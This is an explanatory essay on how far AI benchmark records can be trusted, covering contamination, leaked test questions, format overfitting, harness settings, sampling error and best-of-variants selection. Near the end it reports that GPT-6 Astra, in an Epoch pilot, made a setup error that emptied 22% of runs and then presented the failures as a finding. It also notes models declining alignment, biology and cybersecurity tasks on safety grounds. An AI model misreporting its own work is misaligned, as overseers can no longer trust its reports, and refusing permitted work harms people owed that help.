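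A developer who runs short of good text can repeat it, accept worse text or generate new text. The first two options lose part of the gain from filtering. Progress from curation is therefore different from progress from a larger budget. The first good filter can make training several times more efficient, but the next one starts with a corpus that is already mostly good, so there is less left to improve. If data has been the main source of progress in pretraining, as Patel and Han's results suggest, progress could slow once curation is close to as good as it can be.

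They name synthetic text as the most likely way out, and say they haven't tested it but have no particular reason to think it will fail. ClimbMix, which drew on a source pool that was more than a third synthetic, is an encouraging case at small scale. They also cite AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that much of the past progress in data came from trying a filter, training a model and checking its score. Automated researchers could do much of this. The CLIMB search for a data mixture already works this way, with people choosing only the benchmarks and the budget.

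Specialised text is even scarcer. If a field has only 300 million tokens of usable documents, keeping the best 1% would leave too little to train on, so a team gains more from rewriting, expert correction and well-chosen practice tasks than from stricter filtering.

The latest evidence from frontier models shows no sign of a slowdown. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined losses that OpenAI had published for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Patel and Han's grid stops before this change. Loss figures alone can't show how much of the improvement came from compute, text or design, and code may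 be a favourable case, since a developer can generate new programs and check them by running them.

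## Has the model learned the skill or the test?

Patel and Han's multiplier of 12.0 for data comes from benchmark scores, so anything in a corpus that raises those scores also raises the multiplier, including copies of the test questions. Leaderboard scores don't show whether a model has memorised the answers or learned the subject, and most real cases fall somewhere between the two.

### One question, five kinds of preparation

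Here is an invented question in the style of GSM8K, the benchmark of school maths word problems:

*Maria bakes 4 trays of 12 rolls every morning. She sells each roll for 2 dollars. How much money does she make in 5 days?*

The answer is 4 × 12 × 2 × 5 = 480. Five kinds of training text could help a model get it right. The table lists them from clearly legitimate to clearly invalid.

| Training text | Example |
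|---|---|
| Text from the same domain | A textbook chapter that explains multiplication |
| Practice on the same skill | An exercise on the number of seats in 3 trains, each with 8 carriages of 60 seats |
| Synthetic questions in the benchmark's format | "Tom picks 3 crates of 20 apples every afternoon. He sells each apple for 1 dollar. How much money does he make in 4 days?", with a worked solution ending in 240 |
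| The test question, reworded | "A baker fills 4 trays with a dozen rolls each day, and every roll brings in $2. What are the takings after five days?", with the answer 480 |
| The exact test question | Maria's question, with the answer 480 |

A model trained on the textbook, the train exercise or the question about Tom's apples still has to work out which numbers to multiply. But a model trained on thousands of questions like Tom's, including the GSM8K-style questions in SmolTalk2, also learns the benchmark's patterns, such as that every number in the story matters and that the answer is a positive whole number. A model that has seen the baker's question or Maria's own can give 480 from memory, so its answer isn't evidence that it can do arithmetic.

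Changing the numbers in a question helps show whether a model is calculating or remembering. With 6 trays the answer is 720, and a model that still answers 480 has probably memorised it. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) describe benchmarks in which a small program puts new numbers into every question for each run. They point out that such a program covers only a tiny part of the possible problems, because it keeps producing variations on the old ones.

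### Searching for leaked questions

Developers who have the training corpus can search it for test questions before they train. The usual method is to delete any document that shares too many n-grams (sequences of n words) with the benchmark. Kim and colleagues used 13-word sequences.

Maria's question shows how easily the filter fails. It has 25 words, so it contains 13 sequences of 13 words, all of which include the thirteenth word, "roll". If a web page has the same question with "each one" in place of "each roll", no 13-word sequence matches and the filter keeps the page.

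A filter that looks for five-word sequences would catch that page, since 16 of the 21 sequences in the question are unchanged. It would miss the baker's version, because the longest run of words it shares with Maria's question is "4 trays". It would also flag many homework questions that weren't copied from the test, since "how much money does she make" could end almost any question about a woman's earnings.

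Embeddings compare meaning, so they should place the baker's question close to Maria's, but they will place Tom's apples close too. A cut-off strict enough to catch the better-disguised copies also deletes legitimate practice. No cut-off can separate the two kinds of question, because they are similar in subject and structure and differ in whether the answer is the same.

Both searches need the corpus, which the makers of most open-weight models don't publish. Without it, an outsider can test whether the model completes a test question word for word from its opening, or measure the probability the model assigns to the whole question. Zhang and colleagues use the model's loss on the question, averaged per character instead of per token so that models with different tokenizers can be compared. A low loss may mean that the model was trained on the text or only that the text is easy to predict.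 Word problems are formulaic, so a model trained on thousands of them will assign a fairly high probability to a new one. The Moore–Lewis score addresses the same ambiguity.

Reasoning models make this kind of detection harder. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) tests existing detection methods on models deliberately contaminated before or after being turned into reasoning models, and finds the methods fragile. Many of them rely on the probabilities that a model assigns to text, which reinforcement learning changes.

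### GSM1k, a new test written to match an old one

The remaining method is to write new questions that are as hard as the old ones and compare the model's scores on the two sets. It needs neither the corpus nor the model's probabilities. Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI used this method on GSM8K and called the new set GSM1k.

Human annotators each saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones of similar difficulty without help from language models. A second group solved the new problems without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 passed every review. Because models do worse with larger numbers, the researchers also discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, which left 1,205.

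The comparison is only fair if the new test, GSM1k, is no harder than GSM8K. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. People given 15 minutes solved an average of 4.36 problems from GSM1k and 4.07 from GSM8K, so the new problems may be slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX, which were trained on text from before GSM8K existed, scored about the same on both tests.

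Newer models scored as much as 8 points lower on GSM1k than on the old test. With about 1,200 questions in each set, the gap has a standard error of about 1.6 points for a model that gets 80% right, so an 8-point drop is a real difference, but a 2-point drop in one model may be chance. The pattern across families is more reliable than any single model's result. Nearly every release and size of Microsoft's Phi models and of the French company Mistral's models did better on the old test than on GSM1k. Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama showed the same pattern more weakly. GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did better on GSM1k.

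The strongest models may have avoided the drop because their developers cleaned the training data better, or because a model that can do the arithmetic doesn't benefit from having seen the answer. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for only its largest model.

They also checked whether memorised questions explain the drops. Models that gave GSM8K's test questions a higher probability did tend to have larger gaps, but the link was loose, with a rank correlation of 0.36. The exceptions are more informative:

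- Llemma, an open maths model, found the test questions highly probable, and its makers had found a few of them in its published training data. It had almost no gap.
- Math-Shepherd, a model built on Mistral's, had one of the largest gaps but found the questions fairly improbable. Its makers trained it with a second model that graded each step of its reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the grader passed on the right steps for GSM8K problems.

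Leaking a few questions therefore does not necessarily raise a score. Scores can also be too high without any leak. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this may happen when developers collect training data that resembles the benchmark, or pick the final version of a model by its benchmark score.

*Excess Separability* (2026) adds that a score gap between the two tests is as consistent with imperfect matching as with memorisation, because the new questions might be harder in some way that nobody matched. It proposes training a simple classifier on surface features to tell GSM8K questions from GSM1k questions. If the classifier does no better than chance, the matching worked. If it does much better, its fitted weights will show which features differ. Zhang and colleagues' odd-one-out game was a version of this check with human judges, but a classifier may detect patterns that people overlook.

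### Newer models and newer tests

GSM1k is of limited use for testing today's models. By June 2024 the top models already scored above 95% on GSM8K, which leaves little room for a gap between the two tests. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish their questions by June 2025, so models trained since then may have seen them. *Excess Separability*, from August 2026, still calls GSM1k the clearest existing example of its kind.

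To test reasoning models, researchers have used the AIME mathematics competition, which issues new questions every year. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reported that models trained with reinforcement learning improved significantly on the 2024 questions but dropped sharply on the 2025 ones. This is a weaker test than GSM1k because the 2025 questions were harder and each year has only 30, so one question is worth 3.3 points. But models fine-tuned on worked solutions, including a later version of s1, held up better on the same 2025 questions. Difficulty alone should have hurt both groups, so some of the drop probably reflects overfitting to the older questions.

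The same study found that OpenThinker2, from the OpenThoughts project, did significantly worse than its predecessor on benchmarks that its makers had left out of their announcement. The study attributes this to how they chose the training data. BETR showed the same weakness on benchmarks it had not targeted.

### The phi models

Microsoft's phi models prompted the best-known dispute over synthetic training data. Microsoft trained these small models largely on textbook-style passages and exercises written by a larger model. They scored far above other models of their size, and sceptics suspected that the exercises included reworded benchmark questions.

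Microsoft's researchers had expected the objection. In 2023 they reported deleting more than 40% of the first model's programming exercises, those most similar to the questions in HumanEval, and training it again. It still beat a much larger rival on that benchmark. This is good evidence that copied questions don't explain the score. It can't rule out that practice on similar problems raised the score, because the remaining exercises were still short, self-contained programming problems with known answers, much like HumanEval's.

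The GSM1k results partly supported both sides. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower than on GSM8K, and other Phi models also dropped, so its published score did overstate its ability. But Phi-2 also solved more than half of the new problems, which can't have been in its training data. The drop was about a tenth of its GSM8K score, and even with that reduction Phi-2 was level with Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has more than 25 times as many parameters.

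### What went wrong with SWE-bench Verified

Word problems are short and easy to rewrite. Software tasks are neither, and the best-known benchmark of them failed in two ways at once.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the model receives a description of a bug and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests then check its changes. OpenAI released this version in August 2024 after experts had reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier version. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

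The first is faulty tests, which make scores too low. OpenAI's reviewers examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and found serious problems in 59.4% of them. In one task, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the bug description, so a correct fix with any other function name fails. In another, the task describes one bug but the tests check fixes for three, because the original programmer had fixed them together.

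59.4% of the 138 tasks is 82, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If none of the 82 were solvable from the description alone, a model without inside knowledge could score at most 83.6%. The record at the time was 80.9%, which would leave only 2.7 points for measuring further progress.

The other reason is contamination, which makes scores too high. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns per task. Each model reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the task in some cases. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, produced the corrected line of code and its line number. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5 knew the answers and could have given them away, so OpenAI had another model check for this in the worst cases. The results show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but they don't measure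 how many points the models gained from it.

The two faults also reinforced each other. A faulty test fails a model that works from the task description and passes one that remembers the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description never mentioned, and GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it knew when Django had added the parameter. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the improvement in the record over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Some may have been lucky guesses, but a gain of that size near the top of the table was no longer strong evidence of better programming.

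GPT-5.2 apparently recalled Django's release notes. Any developer would want a coding model trained on these, and on the five-step scale they count as ordinary text from the domain, but they also contained part of the answer to this task. When a benchmark is built from public projects, any sensible training corpus will include its source material, so removing the test items doesn't remove the leak.

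In *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed", one of the ratings used in the benchmark reviews that Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* in October. Epoch had earlier estimated that 5 to 10% of the tasks contained errors, well below OpenAI's 16.4%. When Epoch runs the benchmark, it cuts off the internet and deletes the project's later history so that a model can't look up the fix, but neither step affects what the model learned in training. In a separate review for Epoch, Brand and Denain rate the contamination risk as high and say the tasks are mostly simple fixes in familiar projects.

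OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as the replacement, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination and no model could recite a complete fix. But the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

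If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model can get at most 70 points from the sound ones, so at least ten of the 80.3 points must come from broken tasks. Some of these have tests so lenient that an incomplete fix passes, and others require details that a model could have guessed or remembered.

### Is practice in the test's format fair?

Few people defend training on test questions. Training on questions like Tom's is different and much more common. Developers choose corpora by the benchmark scores of the models trained on them, and Millidge thinks data has improved mainly by becoming closer to the evaluations.

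The argument for training on a benchmark's format is that users often want that format. A person who asks for a calculation wants clear steps and one answer at the end, and practice on GSM8K-style questions teaches a model to give them. Format practice also seems to teach real skill. Zhang and colleagues found that even the most overfitted models could solve new problems, and *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* found that the gains from fine-tuning on worked solutions carried over from one benchmark to another.

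The argument against training for a benchmark is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. A benchmark uses a sample of questions, say a thousand, to represent a much larger set of tasks, and training aimed at those questions raises the score more than it raises ability on the rest. Zhang and colleagues found that several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard for open models did substantially worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K. They concluded that the models' makers were mostly gaming GSM8K.

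Code that passes a software benchmark may also fall short of what users want. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, and reports that they would not have merged many of them. The review covered 95 of the 500 tasks. It doesn't show that training caused the problem, since the tests check only whether the code works. But a developer who trains on that kind of test rewards the model for passing it, whether or not a maintainer would accept the result.

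Which argument applies depends mostly on what the benchmark is for. Bridgewater's document-sorting test was a sample of the job itself, so a model that had learned the format had learned part of the job. The answers to GSM8K's questions aren't useful in themselves, so the benchmark matters only as a sign that a model can handle other calculations. Practising the format makes it a less reliable sign.

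Harvey's Tenet is a mixed case. It improved on Harvey's own benchmark, which matters to a law firm that wants finished memos from a folder of files, but the gain hardly carried over to PRBench, which uses a different format.

The simplest way to check for format effects is to test the same skill in another format. For example, Maria's figures could be put in an email that also mentions the oven temperature, with the question in the subject line. A model that has learned arithmetic should be almost as accurate on this version, but one that has learned to multiply every number in the prompt will wrongly include the temperature.

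In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail, with checks for leaks, a list of the unstated requirements in the tests, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, an obvious subset is the 418 tasks left after removing the 82 that OpenAI found faulty. Using that subset would deal with the bad tests, but a model that had memorised the original fixes would still do well on it.

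## What does a new leaderboard record show?

Even when a benchmark has sound tests and no leaked questions, a record on it reflects the combined effects of the model's design, size, compute and training text. The score also depends on things outside the model, such as the prompt, the software that runs the model, and the number of attempts the developer made before reporting one.

### Settings and software

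Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes how far a score can move without any change to the model. Models play a little-known board game ten times, taking notes as they go. The score is the percentage of 21 objectives met in the better of the last two games. The games produce so much text that the software has to replace the older part with a summary from time to time. In August 2026, Epoch tried summarising when the text reached 250,000 tokens and waiting until it filled about 90% of the model's limit. Compared with waiting, summarising at 250,000 tokens raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 points and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9, shifting the gap between them by about 25 points.

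Epoch then ran each model both ways and published the better result, until the cost led it to fix one setting for most models. It also banned a card that lets a player skip much of the planning Epoch wanted to measure. GPT-6 Astra had used the card to score far above earlier models. This was a legitimate way to win, since the best human player used the card too, but Epoch published the score Astra got without it. Several other models did about as well with the card as without it.

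The harness, the agent software that a model runs in, can matter as much. The Remote Labor Index gives AI models freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and web apps, and measures how often human judges rate the result at least as good as a paid professional's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate rose from 2.5% at the benchmark's release to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The newer models also ran in stronger agent software, so the rise doesn't reflect better models alone. If the newer models all used the same software, their scores are a fairer comparison of the models themselves. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%.

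### Comparisons that isolate data

To credit a gain to data, a researcher has to change the data and keep everything else fixed. Different comparisons fix different things:

| What stays the same | What changes | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, test, software | Whether the model gets extra training | The new data plus the extra compute |
| Starting model, number of training steps | Which text the steps use | How well the text fits the test |
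| Network, compute budget | The whole corpus | Data quality and domain fit together |
| Training text | The network | Model design |

A plain before-and-after test (the first row) overstates the effect of specialised data. Gururangan and colleagues measured by how much, using control runs that trained on unrelated text for the same 12,500 extra steps as the matched runs. On SciERC, extra training on any text accounted for 1.9 points of the 3.5-point gain, and only 1.6 depended on the match. On ACL-ARC, unrelated text accounted for 3.4 of the 12.4 points. These splits are rough, because scores varied by a point or more between random seeds.

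The comparison of ModernBERT and DeBERTaV3 on identical French text is an example of the last row.

A model can improve with specialised training data without setting a record. The best version of RoBERTa gained 4.0 points on SciERC from training on domain and task text but finished half a point behind the previous best result of 81.8. On ACL-ARC it gained 12.6 points and beat the previous record by 4.6. The size of a record margin depends on the other entries on the leaderboard, so it is a poor estimate of what the new data contributed.

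### Sampling error

A test is a sample of the questions that someone could have asked. If a model would get a share p of all such questions right, its score on n of them has a standard error of

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

HyperPartisan, the partisan-news task, has 65 test articles. RoBERTa scored 86.6, which gives √(0.866 × 0.134 / 65), or 4.2 points. Continued pretraining on news raised the score by 1.6 points. One article is worth 1.5 points, so the gain amounts to about one more correct answer. Gururangan and colleagues averaged over five random seeds, but this only reduces the noise from training, because every run faced the same 65 articles. AGNews, with 7,600 test items, has a standard error of 0.3 points. The best version of RoBERTa gained only 0.7 points there, but the evidence for that gain is much better. (Both tasks report F1, so the formula for percentages is an approximation.)

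When two models take the same test, the items that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference. If the new model gains b items and loses c, then

difference = (b − c) / n, with a standard error of about √(b + c) / n

Suppose the adapted model got three articles right that RoBERTa had missed, and missed two that RoBERTa had got right. The gain would be 1.5 points, with a standard error of 3.4 points. If the models disagreed at the same rate, a test would need about 1,200 articles for a 1.6-point gain to be twice its standard error.

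The ACL-ARC record was set on 139 test items. The standard error of one score is about 3.6 points, so the 4.6-point margin over the old record could easily be luck. The 12.6-point gain over plain RoBERTa is more than twice the standard error of that difference (about 5.5), so the evidence that the new data helped is stronger than the evidence for an improvement over the old record.

### Picking the best of several

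Sampling error is harmless on average, because luck is as likely to lower a score as to raise it. That changes when a developer tests several variants and reports the best one. If N variants are equally good and their luck is independent, the expected best score is

expected best = true score + c × SE

where c depends only on N. For two variants c is 0.56. Take a test of 500 questions and variants that would all get 80% in the long run, which gives a standard error of 1.8 points:

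| Variants tested | c | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 81.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 82.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 82.8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 83.6 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 84.0 |

A developer who tested 27 identical models and announced the best score would on average announce a score 3.6 points too high. Retesting the winner on 500 new questions would bring its expected score back to 80. On a fixed test the inflation is usually smaller than in the table, since variants of one model tend to fail on the same questions. It also grows slowly with the number of attempts, so most of it comes from the first ten.

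### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

In 2025 this kind of selection led to a public argument about Chatbot Arena, then the most closely watched leaderboard. Users type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The ratings work like chess ratings, so a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of decided votes, and one rated 11 points above should win about 52%.

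In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied 2 million Arena votes on 243 models. They found that a few large developers could test many variants in private, publish the best result and withdraw the rest. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose open-weight models compete on the Arena. They say they began investigating when one of those models seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

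The Arena's operators first replied that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this skipped the main point, which was that a company can see the scores of dozens of models before choosing which one to release.

LMArena's longer reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, disputes the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had simulated a gain of about 100 points from testing 20 variants. LMArena's simulation put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the 100-point figure depends entirely on the spread of scores that Singh and colleagues chose for their simulation.

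The formula above supports the operators on this point. With 3,000 votes, the standard error of an Arena rating is about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical variants should score about 14 points too high, close to the operators' figure of 11. To gain 100 points from 20 variants, the ratings would need a standard deviation of about 54 points, which sampling luck alone can't produce.

Variants of a model aren't identical, though. One may write longer answers and another friendlier ones, and voters may prefer one style. For illustration, if the true ratings of 27 variants had a standard deviation of 20 points, the best would be about 40 points above the average, and more votes would not remove that lead. The operators see nothing wrong with testing many variants and choosing the best, because they consider helping developers find their best model part of a benchmark's job. Singh and colleagues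 think it leads developers to overfit to the Arena's voters. Both views are consistent with the selected variant being better at winning Arena votes, and a different test is needed to show whether it is better at anything else. However, a competitor that submitted only one variant did not have the same chance to find its best version.

Prompts from Arena users are the best-matched training text anyone could have for the Arena, and developers see the prompts sent to their own models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In an experiment with a fixed training budget, they raised the share of Arena data from 0 to 70%, and the win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This comparison isolates the effect of domain fit, which was very large. LMArena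 answers that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and that a language model judges the answers, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. That is a fair objection, though training on Arena prompts probably also helps somewhat on the Arena itself.

Some of the disagreement is only about which models count as open. LMArena complains that its critics put open models at 8.8% of the leaderboard when the true share is 40.9%. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives the small figure (8.9% in the paper) for fully open models only and lists open-weight models separately at 29.7%. Together they make up 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's number.

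LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes. The new votes reduce the effect of luck in the earlier testing. Singh and colleagues wanted further changes, including a ban on withdrawing scores and a limit of perhaps three private variants at a time. Publishing every variant's score would also show readers how many attempts were behind a record.

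### Tests that the winner built

A company that writes its own benchmark chooses the tasks, and usually also the software and settings for every model in the comparison. Even an honest company will know the best settings for its own model better than those for a rival's. Harvey and Bridgewater both announced wins on tests they had built. Noeri tested its rivals' models itself, but its score for Claude Opus 5.5 on legal work was twice what an outside tester found, so the bias doesn't always favour the company that runs the test.

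Companies also compare new models with their own older ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. This is useful evidence of progress between the two releases, but little evidence of how they compare with competitors' models.

Outside reviews help, but few benchmarks get one. In the round of reviews Stewart announced in October, Epoch AI rated one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and had too little information to judge four more. Epoch also paid an outside auditor to examine its own board-game test. The auditor found a bug in the game software and criticised the note-taking setup for holding models back. Epoch fixed the bug but declined most of the suggested changes to the setup, and said so publicly.

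A newly written or private test mainly helps by avoiding leaked questions, but it can also leave more room for scores to rise. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, launched GDPx on 1 November 2026 with 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) reports that the best model at launch scored 12%. Within four weeks, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%.

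The 2.9-point lead amounts to about six tasks. If each task counts as a pass or a fail, the standard error of the difference is nearly 4 points, so the order of the top two models is uncertain. The order also depends on how to treat refusals. Both models sometimes decline tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment for safety reasons, and a refusal scores nothing. Kan and colleagues therefore publish a second ranking that leaves out those fields and gives partial credit in law and finance, and they say either ranking could be called correct. A buyer who needs help with biology should use the first ranking, because a refusal is a failure for that buyer.

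The advantage of using a new test fades because developers can train on similar tasks once they have seen a few, and each release gives them another score to tune towards. Developers could fit their models even to the Arena, which had fresh questions every day.

### Two models, level on an index and 17 points apart at work

Combining many benchmarks can reduce the effects of luck and bias in any single one. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmark scores to place every model on one scale. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that gives the expected score of a model at each point on the scale. This allows comparisons between models that were tested on different benchmarks.

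A model can lead on an overall index and trail on one kind of task. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when GPT-6 Astra came out, it scored 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software benchmarks alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. The estimates can also change without a new version of the model, and by late October Fable 5.1's had risen to 166.

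Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing charts and planning research. It grades the output against a list of requirements for human employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the requirements on average. The paper stresses that this is a failing mark, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, and then presented the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

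A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the next versions were no longer level. Astra averaged 65% again and Fable averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on the index. Neither met the employee standard on any task.

| Test | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | roughly level | roughly level |
| Epoch's own work tasks | 65% | 82% |
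| GDPx | 19.3% | 16.4% |

Part of the 17-point gap could be chance, because Epoch's October test had only 11 tasks. If the difference between the models had a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, the average would have a standard error of about 6 points, and the gap is nearly three times that. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmark results and performance at work can differ because most benchmarks use tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train for them. At Epoch, models did better on well-defined work such as coding and worse on work that called for judgement. The test also reflects only one employer's taste, and another organisation's tasks might favour Astra.

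### A buyer, a researcher and a forecaster

A buyer with one narrow task can mostly ignore the overall ranking. The business newsletter Every points out that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 scored 96% and 93% on a test of graduate-level science, but that these scores don't measure how well either model does a particular company's work. It recommends building a test from the corrections people already make to AI output. The sample can be small but not tiny. Suppose two models disagree on 20 of 100 documents, and the first is right on 14 of those and the second on 6. The first model's lead is 8 points, with a standard error of 4.5. With 300 documents and the same proportions, the standard error falls to 2.6 and the lead is clear.

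The buyer should test the untuned open model with careful instructions before paying for specialised training. The test documents must not appear in the training set. The most useful score is often the share of outputs that need no correction, because a model that meets 65% of the requirements on every task may not save any time.

To show that a new architecture is better, a researcher has to train the old design on the same text and tune it equally. The researcher also has to define what counts as an equal training budget, because two designs can differ severalfold in processor time per token. If the researcher tries 20 settings for the new network and one for the old, and all the settings are equally good, luck alone would give the new network a lead of about 3.3 points on a 500-question test. Repeating the comparison with several random seeds and more than one corpus and model size makes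 the claim stronger. If the new design wins only on the corpus used to develop it, it may be winning because it suits that corpus.

Records are hard to forecast from because a trend line of them mixes better models with better software, more attempts and revised tests. Records also tend to rise as more teams enter. If a leaderboard grows from 10 to 50 equally good models with independent luck, the expected top score rises by 0.7 standard errors even though the models are no better. Trends can also break suddenly. Epoch's early runs of its board-game test showed little sign that models learned from practice, but by October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 was completing five more objectives after ten games than after two, in one of the settings Epoch tried. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter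 for AI research are becoming harder to measure. A test that models have nearly solved, such as SWE-bench Verified, leaves little room to measure further progress.

The gap between open and closed models is especially sensitive to the choice of benchmark. Stewart puts the best open-weight model about six or seven months behind closed ones on cybersecurity tests. A record by a specialised open model can make the gap look smaller, because its makers trained it for that test and the makers of the closed model may not have. For a forecast, the fairer comparison is between general models on tests that neither side has had time to train for. A gap measured in months also depends on how fast closed models are improving. If they gain 2 points a month, a 13-point gap equals six and a half months. If they speed up to 4 points a month, the same gap equals a little over three months, although the open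 model is no closer in ability.

### Questions to ask of any record

- What did the starting model score on the same test, with the same prompt and software?
- Did the design, the size or the compute change along with the data?
- How many items does the test have, and is the lead more than about twice its standard error?
- How many variants, settings or attempts did the developer try, and did the winner face fresh questions afterwards?
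- Who wrote the test, who ran it, and who chose the settings for the rival models?
- Could the training data contain the test questions or close copies of them?
- Which strong models are missing from the comparison?
- Does the lead hold on a different test of the same skill, or on a sample of the reader's own work?
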